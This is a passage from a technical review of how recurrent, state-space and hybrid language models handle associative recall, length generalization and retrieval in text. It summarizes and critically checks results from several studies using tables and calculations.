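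Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer a broader explanation, which they call the unexplored states hypothesis. Training normally starts every sequence with an empty memory state, so a model trained on 2,048-token sequences only encounters states that 2,048 tokens can produce. On longer sequences, it has to read from states unlike any it saw in training. In one small Mamba-2 model, the spread of state values nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

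If the hypothesis is right, a model should improve once it has trained on such states, even if it never sees a longer sequence. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave released Mamba-2 models another 100 training steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training, with different starting memories:

- **Plain random noise** helped the 370-million-parameter model slightly and the two larger ones not at all.
- **Noise with the mean and variance of real final states** helped the two smaller models a great deal, but not the one with 1.3 billion parameters.
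- **The final state of an unrelated sequence** fixed all three up to 32,000 tokens. With 500 steps, the method worked up to 128,000.

The method worked better when the starting memory was more realistic, as the hypothesis predicts. The result also qualifies Chen and colleagues' threshold. A model can learn to handle a full memory from short training sequences, and may need very long ones only if its memory always starts empty.

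"Fixed" in this experiment means that the models predicted text no worse at late positions than at early ones. A model could do that by ignoring everything old, so recall is a stricter test. After fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens with realistic noise, the 780-million-parameter model found the passkey every time in 256,000 tokens, so it did keep old information, though the passkey was only five digits. When a small model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy 300 tokens, starting from used states raised its accuracy from 27 to 47 per cent. Familiar states help a model use its memory on longer inputs, but much of the problem remains when the model has more to remember.

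### Four pairs in a haystack

Unfamiliar states cannot explain a failure at the training length itself. Boesch and Wee found one in their haystack test with four pairs. They trained two-layer versions of Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution at lengths of 64, 128 and 256, with five random seeds for each combination. All 45 runs scored between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. Attention scored 100 per cent in all 15 of its runs. (An earlier sweep up to 512 tokens was also flat at chance, but it used one-layer models, and Boesch and Wee set it aside because one-layer attention failed too.)

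They then changed only the training of the Gated DeltaNet model, which in these experiments read the sequence in both directions. They used a distance curriculum, picking a random gap between zero and the maximum for each training batch, but always tested at the maximum. Accuracy at 64 tokens rose from 2.1 to 100 per cent.

That is the best case. Most runs either learned the task or fell far short, so Boesch and Wee count the runs that passed 80 per cent. In the last six rows of the table, the distractors include decoys that reuse the real keys with false values.

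| Length | Distractors | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Ordinary | Maximum gap only | 0 of 5 |
| 64 | Ordinary | Maximum gap, four graded answers per sequence | 1 of 10 |
| 64 | Ordinary | Random gaps | 7 of 10 |
| 64 | Ordinary | Random gaps, four graded answers | 6 of 10 |
| 64 | Decoys | Random gaps, four graded answers | 3 of 10 |
| 64 | Decoys | Gap grows on a fixed schedule | 9 of 10 |
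| 256 | Decoys | Random gaps | 0 of 9 |
| 256 | Decoys | Gap grows on a fixed schedule | 4 of 5 |
| 512 | Decoys | Gap grows on a fixed schedule | 0 of 6 |
| 512 | Decoys | Gap grows only while accuracy stays above 60% | 6 of 6 |

At 512 tokens, the fixed schedule had lengthened the gaps faster than the model could learn them. Lengthening the gap only after the model had mastered the current one solved the problem, with final accuracies of 82.5 to 99.3 per cent. A left-to-right version of the model also learned the 64-token task with random gaps and four graded answers, in 5 of 10 runs. Attention also had difficulty with the curriculum, succeeding in 6 of 10 runs with rotary position encoding and in none of 5 with absolute positions.

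Lack of capacity is the easiest explanation to rule out. All three recurrent designs had recalled eight pairs perfectly with a single layer. A 64-token sequence has room for only about 30 pairs, and Gated DeltaNet with its convolution could recall 32, so it could have stored every distractor and still answered correctly.

For the same reason, interference is a doubtful explanation at 64 tokens, though Boesch and Wee attribute the result to interference under sparse supervision. The sparse supervision part of their explanation needs some refinement, because quadrupling the number of graded answers made little difference, while including short gaps made a large one. The models probably lacked answers that were close enough to the pairs to teach them what to store.

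Boesch and Wee also reject decay, because accuracy did not fall with distance. But accuracy was already at its minimum at 64 tokens, so it could not drop further. A model that starts training with a retention of 0.9 per token would keep only 0.3 per cent of a value after 55 tokens, leaving almost no gradient for learning to retain more. Random gaps would fix this problem too, because the short ones give a usable training signal from the start. The experiment rules out decay as a fixed limit of the architecture, but not as the reason the model failed to start learning when trained at the full gap.

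The curriculum also worked on much larger recurrent models that Boesch and Wee converted from transformers. At 1.7 billion parameters, all three runs succeeded fully when the gap advanced only after success, compared with one partial success in three runs without this rule. The models that solved the task still scored at chance on tokens outside their training range, so they had learned to recall particular symbols rather than to recall in general.

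### When relevance depends on an earlier question

In the haystack test, a token's position or type can show whether it matters, but often only the question shows that. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) therefore put the question first, giving two Mamba-2 language models, with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters, a name to look for and then a phone book. The models only had to keep one ten-digit number and could in principle ignore every other entry, but their accuracy fell as the phone book grew.

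Writing the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. The number to be stored was the same, so the extra word must have helped the model recognise it. Yarden and colleagues traced the effect to the gates by running the model with and without the word, then copying the gate values for the ten digits from one run into the other. Accuracy changed almost entirely with the gate values, whichever way they were copied. Multiplying those ten tokens' gate values by a constant could make recall nearly perfect or destroy it.

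This is strong evidence against lack of capacity, and against decay as an unavoidable loss, because the same state kept the number well enough once the gates had opened wide for it. The problem is that the information about which entry is the right one arrives too late. Each layer computes its gates from the current token's representation at that layer. With the extra word, a simple classifier could identify the right entry from this representation after one or two layers. Without it, that took nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the information only several layers after that. But most of the benefit of correcting the gates came from the early and middle layers, some of which had already processed the number without opening their gates wide for it.

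Yarden and colleagues leave open whether different training would make the signal arrive sooner or whether the gate needs a better input. Casti and colleagues' model is a small example of the second approach, since its gate has its own memory. When the marker in the induction-head task was a sequence of four tokens, their model stayed above 99 per cent at 128 tokens, eight times the training length, while the plain selective layer scored 20 per cent. A complete Mamba block would have had a better chance than the plain layer, because its short convolution spans four tokens and could have recognised the marker. The convolution could not do the same for a name thousands of tokens earlier.

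## Adding attention or a growing memory to recurrent models

If a model doesn't know which pair it needs until the question comes, it must still be able to find that pair then. Hybrids make this possible by combining recurrent layers, which have a fixed-size state, with some attention layers, which keep past tokens in a cache. Other designs use only recurrent layers but let their memory grow with the sequence.

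### The cost at 64,000 tokens

A typical hybrid repeats a fixed pattern, such as three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. Each layer works on the output of the one below and updates its own state or cache. With this pattern, memory and compute still grow as they do in a transformer, but only in the attention layers, which are a quarter of the total.

Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, divide the sequence into segments and save the memory state at the end of each one. If the memory is a matrix $M^{(i)}$ for segment $i$, the output at token $t$ in segment $s$ is

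$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \gamma_t^{(i)}\, q_t^{\top} M^{(i)}.$$

The gate $\gamma_t^{(i)}$ measures the similarity between a vector computed from the current token and the average of segment $i$. If the gates were constant, the model could add all the matrices in advance and would again have a single fixed-size state. A sparse version reads only the few saved states that look most relevant.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Linear Attention*, keep far fewer states by letting the older ones cover more tokens. The groups follow the binary form of the position. After 14 tokens they contain 8, 4 and 2 tokens, and the current token has a group of its own. As new tokens arrive, small groups merge into larger ones, and the model adds their matrices together. It then reads all the groups with weights $\lambda$ that it computes from the current token:

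$$o_t = \sum_{\ell} \lambda_t^{(\ell)}\, q_t^{\top} S_t^{(\ell)}.$$

After 64,000 tokens, the groups contain 32,768, 16,384, 8,192, 4,096, 2,048 and 512 tokens. A sequence of this length never needs more than 17 matrices per head.

The table gives the calculated resource use for one head with vectors of 128 entries. For each new token, the model uses each stored number in one multiplication.

| Design | Numbers stored at 64,000 tokens | Multiplications for reading, whole sequence |
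|---|---|---|
| Attention | 16.4 million | 524 billion |
| Hybrid with three recurrent layers per attention layer, average per layer | 4.1 million | 132 billion |
| Memory caching, 256-token segments | 4.1 million | 132 billion |
| Log-linear attention | At most 279,000 | At most 18 billion |
| One fixed-size state | 16,384 | 1 billion |

Memory caching matches the hybrid only because of the segment length. A 128-by-128 state takes as much memory as the cache entries for 64 tokens, so memory caching with segments shorter than 64 tokens would need more memory than attention does. Behrouz and colleagues used segments of 16 to 512 tokens.

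Production models shrink the cache further by sharing key and value vectors between heads. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, 16 attention layers and a cache of 64 KiB per token. At 64,000 tokens, the cache takes 3.9 GiB. If all 64 layers used the same kind of attention, it would take 15.6 GiB.

### Tasks that need both kinds of layer

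Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, study tasks in which the model must work out from a long input what to look up, and then look it up. They analyse two of these tasks in detail:

- **Selective copying.** The vocabulary has $N$ number tokens and $M$ others. The model finds the last number in the sequence and outputs the token that many places from the end. (This differs from the task of the same name described earlier.)
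- **Associative recall with decoding.** The vocabulary has $W$ words and the bits 0 and 1. The bits are scattered among the words and together spell the binary code of one word. The model outputs the token after that word's last occurrence.

Suppose the words A, B, C and D have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the sequence C A 1 D C B 0 A D, the bits spell 10, the code for C. B follows the last C, so the answer is B.

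Copying and recall each have hard inputs on which a pure state space model needs a state of about $N \log M$ bits for copying, or $W \log W$ bits for recall, to succeed 90 per cent of the time. All the bits of the code may come after the words, so the state must keep enough information to answer a question about any word.

The transformers in the proof use sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends to only a fixed number of recent tokens. If two sequences agree in their last $R$ tokens but have different answers, the layers' window sizes must add up to at least $R$. The number or the first bit may be near the start, so this total must grow in proportion to the sequence length. Full attention meets the condition, but its cache also grows with the length.

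Cooper and colleagues also state a general theorem for state space models. If the answers to some $q$ questions together determine all $m$ relevant tokens, the theorem requires a state of order $m \log |V| - q \log |Y|$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary and $Y$ is the set of possible answers. But $q$ answers can determine $m$ tokens only if $q \log |Y|$ is at least $m \log |V|$, so the bound as printed is never positive. The limits for the two tasks still hold, because they also follow from the counting argument that applies to any fixed-size memory.

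Their hybrid for selective copying has a Mamba layer that stores the latest number and an attention layer that uses it to find the right token. The hybrid for recall has a Mamba layer, which collects the bits, and two attention layers. It succeeds 99 per cent of the time if the words are drawn uniformly at random. In both hybrids, the recurrent state needs only about $\log |V|$ bits, and the size of the attention window does not depend on the sequence length.

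However, the window depends on the vocabulary. It grows in proportion to $N$ for copying and, apart from logarithmic factors, to $|V|$ for recall. With 4,096 words, the window must span about 18,900 tokens to have a 99 per cent chance of containing the right word. With 16,384 words, it would need about 75,000 tokens, so it would have to cover the whole of a 64,000-token context. Storing 18,900 tokens also takes more memory than the roughly 49,000 bits that a state space model needs under the theorem. The theory therefore shows that a hybrid can avoid a window that grows with the context, but not that it needs less total memory than a state space model.

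Hybrids showed a similar advantage among small trained models. In selective copying, hybrids with about 2,000 parameters reached perfect accuracy, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90 per cent. A hybrid with its attention layer first did no better than the pure models, as expected if the recurrent layer has to find the number before attention can use it. In recall with decoding, the hybrid passed 50 per cent, while no pure model passed 40. Most of the transformers in these tests had windowed attention, so the results are weaker evidence about full attention.

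*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports the same division of labour in hybrid language models. Linear attention helps build the query, and softmax attention performs the lookup.

### Retrieval in trained hybrids

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared transformers, state space models and hybrids with 150 to 160 million parameters. In their n-gram task, the model receives two tokens from earlier in the sequence and must return the three that followed them. Hybrids learned this fastest, reaching 95 per cent accuracy on 100 tokens with about a tenth as much data as pure state space models and less than transformers with RoPE.

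A hybrid with one attention block after every four Mamba blocks did much better than Mamba alone. Hybrids with an attention block after every one, two or three Mamba blocks also learned faster than the transformer. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that attention corrects the compressed state. Mamba's short convolution probably also helps, because it acts as a previous-token head from the start of training. Transformers without position encodings, in which neighbouring tokens are harder to identify, learned as slowly as the state space models.

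The hybrids also extrapolated best. After training on sequences of at most 100 tokens, they stayed nearly perfect until the sequences approached 1,000 tokens, while the transformer with RoPE degraded badly. However, the hybrids in this test had the highest share of attention blocks, and 1,000 tokens is still a short sequence.

Hybrids no longer did best when the model had to name a token's position in a sequence of 200. The transformer with RoPE reached 95 per cent accuracy after about 7 million examples and the hybrids after about 12 million. Pure state space models did not reach that accuracy within 20 million examples, whatever their state size. Models with Mamba blocks learned the positions at the beginning and end first and gave neighbouring positions similar representations. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think this similarity slows learning, since the task requires telling neighbouring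 positions apart.

### Sparse attention chosen by content

A hybrid can save compute by limiting its attention layers to a few tokens. A sliding window selects the most recent ones, which may not include the answer. Zhan and colleagues instead choose tokens by content, using locality-sensitive hashing. Random projections sort the query and key vectors into bins so that similar vectors tend to land together, and each query attends only to nearby keys in its own bin.

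One state space layer followed by one such attention layer can provably solve joint recall, in which the value depends on both a context and a key. For a table of $n$ values, the model needs about $n \log^2 n$ steps and a state whose dimension is on the order of $\log n$. If the attention pattern is fixed in advance and each query sees $k$ tokens, the state dimension must be on the order of $n/k$.

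Their full method, HAX, adds a small network that selects keys likely to matter to many queries. The experiment used two-layer models with a width of 64, and each query could attend to at most 64 keys. The tables had 5 to 16 contexts and 5 to 16 keys per context. These are average accuracies over three seeds, at the best of three learning rates:

| Added to the recurrent model | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
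|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| Twice the width, no attention | 34.5% | 59.2% |
| Sliding window | 18.7% | 70.6% |
| Hashing | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Key selection | 36.6% | 60.1% |
| Hashing and key selection (HAX) | 38.0% | 74.3% |

HAX did best with both models, but the results fit the theory poorly. Hashing alone should be enough to solve the task, yet it made both models worse. The sliding window came within four points of HAX on Mamba-2, although in theory it needs a larger state. For the original Mamba, doubling the width helped nearly as much as HAX. The proof concerns what the models could do with suitable weights, which training evidently did not find. Samba, an existing hybrid of Mamba and sliding-window attention, scored 6.3 per cent, the rate for guessing among 16 values.

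### Growing memories on MQAR

Guo and colleagues tested log-linear attention on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs. The table gives mean accuracies over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Width | Mamba-2 | Log-linear Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Log-linear Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46.9% (2.3) | 55.9% (9.1) | 38.4% (1.0) | 40.0% (1.4) | At least 99% |
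| 32 | 75.1% (4.9) | 76.5% (4.8) | 79.0% (2.1) | 84.4% (1.2) | At least 99% |
| 64 | 89.6% (6.1) | 92.9% (2.7) | At least 99% | At least 99% | At least 99% |

The gains are modest, probably because of the test's layout. If 64 pairs fill the first 128 tokens, all of those tokens are in a single group for every later query. The extra matrices keep the padding separate from the pairs, but the pairs get no more room than they would in an ordinary fixed-size state.

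*Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (Islam and Cong, 2026) adds a second set of groups that starts from the beginning of the sequence. These groups double in size (1, 2, 4, 8 tokens and so on) and never merge. When the first 256 tokens contain 128 pairs, the fullest group holds about 64 pairs instead of all 128. The second set adds 16 matrices per head at 64,000 tokens, for a total of at most 33.

They trained two-layer models with a width of 64 on 512-token sequences and averaged the results over ten seeds:

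| Model | Average over 32, 64, 96 and 128 pairs | 128 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Bilateral log-linear | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Log-linear | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The bilateral model's overall score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across seeds, lower than that of either Mamba-2 or log-linear attention. The finer groups may not account for the whole gain. The model sums what it reads from all the groups, and the query token alone does not determine which group contains its key, so crosstalk from the other groups can remain. The second set of groups also has no decay and has a gate that can keep out filler tokens, and either of these could help on this task.

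Memory caching addresses the problem of choosing a group by making its gates depend on each segment's content. Behrouz and colleagues tested this on question answering and information extraction, using a recurrent model called Titans. Gated caching raised the model's average accuracy from 31.8 to 40.5 per cent. When the gates no longer depended on content, accuracy fell to 33.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing segments by content. They also report that memory caching achieved the best MQAR accuracy for a given width among the recurrent models they compared, averaged over five seeds.

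Behrouz and colleagues also compared the two ways of dividing the past in a model whose memory is a small neural network. When it had to find a number in 16,000 tokens, the model scored 28.2 per cent with one fixed memory, 18.0 per cent with logarithmic groups and 54.8 per cent with gated caching. A transformer scored 94.2 per cent. They attribute the logarithmic scheme's low score to compressing about 8,000 tokens into one memory. But with segments of up to 512 tokens, caching also stores at least 32 states at this length, about twice as many as the logarithmic scheme can.

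Some log-linear models fail to learn MQAR at all. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* computes the group weights with a small network instead of a linear formula, but this did not remove the risk of a failed run. Across three network sizes with 11 seeds each, 27 of the 33 runs scored at least 96 per cent, and the other six scored about 3.3 per cent, close to the rate for guessing among 32 values.

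How much they reduced it is unclear, because the paper's figures for the original formula conflict. One table gives a mean of 2.9 per cent over five seeds at 32 pairs, with a best run of 99.3 per cent, but a single run that good would bring the mean to at least 19.9 per cent. Elsewhere the paper reports the mean of 60.9 per cent discussed earlier. All these runs used one learning rate, whereas Guo and colleagues tuned theirs, so the failures may be partly due to tuning.

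### Hybrids in large language models

In March 2026, Lambert wrote in *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that hybrids were far from new among open-weight models, naming Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Most of the models in the next table have three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

| Model | Year | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
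| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Ling 2.5 | 2026 | Lightning Attention | 7 |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | KDA | 3 |

*Kimi Linear*, the paper by the model's developers, gives the ratio for Kimi Linear, and Marie's *Qwen3.5 Medium Models* (2026) gives the one for Qwen3.5. Raschka gives the ratios for Qwen3-Next and Ling 2.5, and *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, also by Raschka, gives the one for Solar Open 2. Not every developer has switched. According to the Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5*, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache instead of replacing most of the attention layers.

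Three to one is also the sparsest ratio at which the hybrids tested by Pantazopoulos and colleagues learned n-gram retrieval faster than a transformer. They did not test ratios as sparse as Ling 2.5's seven to one. Their models were much smaller and read at most 1,000 tokens, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Kimi Linear* reports that its model matched or beat full attention on short-context, long-context and reinforcement-learning tasks when both were trained at the same scale. Synthetic recall tests have mostly examined the recurrent layers of such models in isolation. *MDN* (2026), for instance, trained a new recurrent layer on MQAR with up to 256 tokens and 64 pairs, tested it on up to 2,000 tokens, and found it competitive with KDA, Kimi Linear's recurrent layer. Such tests measure how much the recurrent layers can recall on their own, but in the complete model, the attention layers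 could retrieve a pair even if KDA had lost it.

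## What synthetic recall says about language models

The case for MQAR rests on the assumption that an architecture that does badly at it will also do badly at something that matters in text. To check this, researchers need a way to find the places in ordinary text where a model has to recall something.

### Recall in ordinary text

To find tokens that a model could predict by recall, Arora and colleagues looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that occurred more than once in the same passage, and took the second token of each repeat. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later comes back to "Tim", a model can predict "Rice" by looking up what followed "Tim" the first time. Models also learn common pairs such as "of the" during training, so they counted only pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. This rule misses recall from a paraphrase and includes some tokens that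 a model could guess from the topic, but a program can apply it to millions of tokens. The tokens that meet the rule, called recall tokens below, make up 6.4 per cent of tokens in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

The table gives perplexities for the smaller models that Arora and colleagues trained, each on 10 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
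|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.0 | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.6 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.6 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.1 | 6.8 | 12.6 |

Hyena and RWKV did much worse than attention on the recall tokens and slightly better on the other tokens, perhaps because they had more parameters. Hyena's loss (the logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats) was 0.84 nats higher than attention's on the recall tokens. These tokens make up 6.4 per cent of the text, so they contribute 0.054 nats to the overall gap. The gap over all tokens was 0.052 nats, so the recall tokens account for all of it.

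Arora and colleagues put the share at 82 per cent, averaged over the gated convolutions. That figure may be a little high. They report 98.2 per cent for a Hyena model with 358 million parameters, but the same formula gives about 65 per cent when applied to the perplexities they print for it. In any case, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better on recall tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43.

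An experiment by Eyuboglu and colleagues gives better evidence that recall was the cause. They replaced three layers of a BaseConv model with layers that used attention only at tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence. Perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, and overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full attention model. The same amount of attention at random positions did not help.

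Two released models with 7 billion parameters, RWKV and the transformer Llama 2, were also given an MQAR-like test without being trained on it. The sequences had 1,024 tokens and between 16 and 256 key-value pairs. RWKV's predictions of the values got worse as the number of pairs rose, but Llama 2's did not.

### The same measurement on newer models

In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained a softmax transformer and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web text with a context of 4,096 tokens. Only 1.7 per cent of the tokens were recall tokens. The difference from 2023 comes partly from the tokenizer and partly from the text. The share was 4.3 per cent on the portion of the Pile that is still available, with the type of tokenizer used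 in 2023.

The table shows how much higher each model's loss was than that of softmax attention, in nats.

| Tokens | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recall tokens | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Earlier occurrence up to 511 tokens back | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Earlier occurrence at least 512 tokens back | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All other tokens | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

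A difference of 0.46 nats means that DeltaNet typically gave the right token about 63 per cent of the probability that softmax attention gave it. This is a clear deficit, but gated convolutions of similar size were further behind in 2023, by 0.66 to 0.89 nats on recall tokens. The comparison is rough because the texts differ.

The 82 per cent figure does not hold for these models. By the 2023 formula, recall tokens account for about 7 per cent of DeltaNet's overall gap, 16 per cent of GLA's and 20 per cent of Gated DeltaNet's. Rounding in the published losses makes these shares uncertain by several points, and by more for Gated DeltaNet. KDA has no overall gap, since its average loss is slightly lower than that of softmax attention. Average loss has thus become a poor guide to recall, because KDA still recalls distant pairs less well than softmax attention does.

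Lindqvist and Orvieto then checked whether the second mention of a rare token came right after the same token as the first mention did. When it did and the first mention was at least 512 tokens back, the linear models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats behind softmax attention. When the preceding token was different, they were only 0.02 to 0.20 nats behind. The linear models are therefore weak mainly when the text supplies an exact cue, as MQAR always does.

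The same pattern appears in question answering. On four standard datasets with the relevant document in the prompt, softmax attention averaged 29 per cent and KDA, the best of the linear models, averaged 30 per cent. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspected that the models differed in recall in a way the questions did not show, so they replaced each question with the four words that preceded the answer in the document. The averages rose to 69 per cent for softmax attention and 53 per cent for KDA.

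A model might know some of the answers from training. For a stricter test, they replaced the answer throughout the document with random words of similar length, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". On questions from the TriviaQA dataset, these are the shares of cases in which each model gave the replacement:

| Prompt after the document | Softmax attention | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 16.4% | 14.4% |
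| Four words before the answer | 73.8% | 60.3% |

With the original question, both models gave the real answer almost as often as the replacement, evidently from what they had learned in training, since the real answer was no longer in the document. The random words were also strange answers, which must have lowered the scores. But the prompt made a far bigger difference than the architecture. Most failures on ordinary questions were common to both models, probably because they failed to identify which part of the document the question referred to. MQAR does not test that step.

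### Storage or training

Limited storage probably does not explain the linear models' deficit in these tests. A context of 4,096 tokens contains at most 4,095 neighbouring pairs. A single DeltaNet layer of this size retrieved 3,442 pairs in the capacity experiments, and the language models have 20 such layers. Storage could become the limit in much longer texts.

Another test measured how well the trained language models could copy. Each model read a passage and then predicted every token of a second copy, with the correct earlier tokens always supplied. For passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention got 95.4 per cent of the copied tokens right and DeltaNet 56 per cent. For passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet got about 50 per cent, the same as it scored without seeing the passage. Softmax attention did worse, at 33 per cent, because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as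 its training context.

After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8 per cent accuracy. With further training on longer passages, it reached 98 per cent at 16,384 tokens. The state was no larger than before, so the ordinary model had not learned to use it this way. However, the fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on text that the model had not just read, from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

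Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore looked for a milder change that would keep the usual training objective. They combined two:

1. **Repeated sentences.** They copied short stretches of text, about 64 tokens on average, to a later point in the same context, until roughly 10 per cent of the text was copied. This raised the share of recall tokens from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent.
2. **A reweighted loss.** For each token, they compared the probability that the model gave it with the full context and with at most 512 tokens of context. If the full context raised the probability by a factor of more than $e$ (about 2.7), they multiplied the token's weight in the loss by that factor, up to a maximum of 5.

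If the longer context raises a token's probability from 10 to 40 per cent, for example, the token gets a weight of 4. A rise to only 20 per cent leaves the weight at 1. One drawback is that a token gets no extra weight if the model has not yet begun to use the distant cue, even if the cue would help.

Both changes applied only to the last fifth of training. On average, they raised the linear models' accuracy by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points at question answering. However, they also increased average perplexity on two standard text benchmarks by 2.0.

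The paper says the changes close the gap because the retrained linear models had lower loss on distant recall tokens than the original softmax model. But softmax attention also improves with this training. The next table gives the difference in loss on recall tokens at least 512 tokens after their earlier occurrence.

| Comparison, in nats | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
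| Both models trained normally | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Linear model retrained, softmax trained normally | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Both retrained | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

When both models get the new training, the gap shrinks by only 29 to 40 per cent. Ordinary training leaves much of the linear models' capacity unused, and some of softmax attention's as well, but softmax attention still learns more about distant recall from the same data. The experiment can't show whether more training of this kind would close the remaining gap.

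Training with the changes for longer does help. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained another KDA model with both changes from the start, and its accuracy at extracting facts reached 48.9 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for KDA after ordinary training and 52.1 per cent for the ordinary softmax model. Its perplexity was no worse than that of the KDA model given the changes only at the end. However, this was a single run, and the softmax model reached 65.4 per cent with the changes only at the end.

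The gains were less reliable when the model had to write out a complete answer. In simple needle-in-a-haystack tests of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, training KDA with both changes throughout raised the share of complete answers from 37.2 to 54.4 per cent. But the ordinary KDA model got 91.9 per cent of individual answer tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens and a slightly different prompt. At that rate, a ten-token answer would be completely right only 43 per cent of the time if errors were independent. MQAR avoids this difficulty because its values are one token long.

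### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Even on the synthetic task, two models with similar scores may be doing different things. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, traced how small two-layer models answer a single query about 32 pairs. (The first author is Aryaman Arora. The 2023 analysis was led by Simran Arora and Sabri Eyuboglu.) Their method has three steps:

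1. Run the model on a normal sequence and save its internal vectors.
2. Replace the relevant key in the sequence with a different one, so that the model can no longer find the answer.
3. Run the model on the changed sequence, but put back the saved vector at one position just before the second layer, and see whether the right answer returns.

If putting back the vector at the value's position restores the answer, the first layer must have copied the key there, as an induction circuit does. If putting back the vector at the query's position restores it, the first layer has retrieved the answer by itself. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for models of width 256. Based is a 2024 design that alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

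| Model | Normal sequence | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Based and Mamba differ by only eight points, but Based performs associative recall across two layers, while Mamba does so in one. Within that layer, Mamba's short convolution moves information about the key to a neighbouring position, and the state space component then performs the retrieval. Mamba failed completely when the convolution spanned fewer than two tokens.

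Arora, Rathi and colleagues then tried a test closer to language, in which a grammar generates the sequence and a key and its value need not be neighbours. Each architecture used the same mechanism as before. But when they removed Mamba's short convolution, it still learned the new test, using a two-layer induction mechanism instead. This version of Mamba would have seemed unable to retrieve anything if they had used only the simpler, standard task, so results on that task can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

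### Whether the rankings carry over

If synthetic recall were a good proxy, models should come out in the same order on text. Among Lindqvist and Orvieto's four linear models, they do not:

| Model | Tokens copied by a single layer, out of 4,096 | Extra loss on recall tokens in text |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | 0.18 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 | 0.14 |
| GLA | 2,738 | 0.22 |
| KDA | 1,988 | 0.12 |

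KDA copied the fewest tokens and has the smallest deficit in text. DeltaNet was also one of the two best linear models on MQAR but comes third here. One explanation is that these texts seldom require a layer to hold thousands of items, so choosing the right things to store matters more, and flexible decay may help with that.

Larger architectural differences carry over better to language models. Brösamle tested softmax attention, LEMA and Gated DeltaNet on synthetic recall, where softmax attention and LEMA could handle thousands of pairs and Gated DeltaNet could not. Brösamle then trained language models with each architecture, using up to 834 million parameters, and measured their loss on repeated rare word pairs. Softmax attention was best at every distance. At the longest distances, an earlier occurrence of the pair lowered the loss by 2.1 nats for LEMA and 0.7 for Gated DeltaNet.

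That much agrees with the synthetic result. But Gated DeltaNet beat LEMA at short distances, and although LEMA had matched softmax attention on the synthetic task, it was well behind on text. Brösamle attributes part of this to the difficulty of training LEMA. About a tenth of the heads in the largest LEMA model never found a match. In a smaller LEMA model, training on five times as much text improved the average loss but made recall worse.

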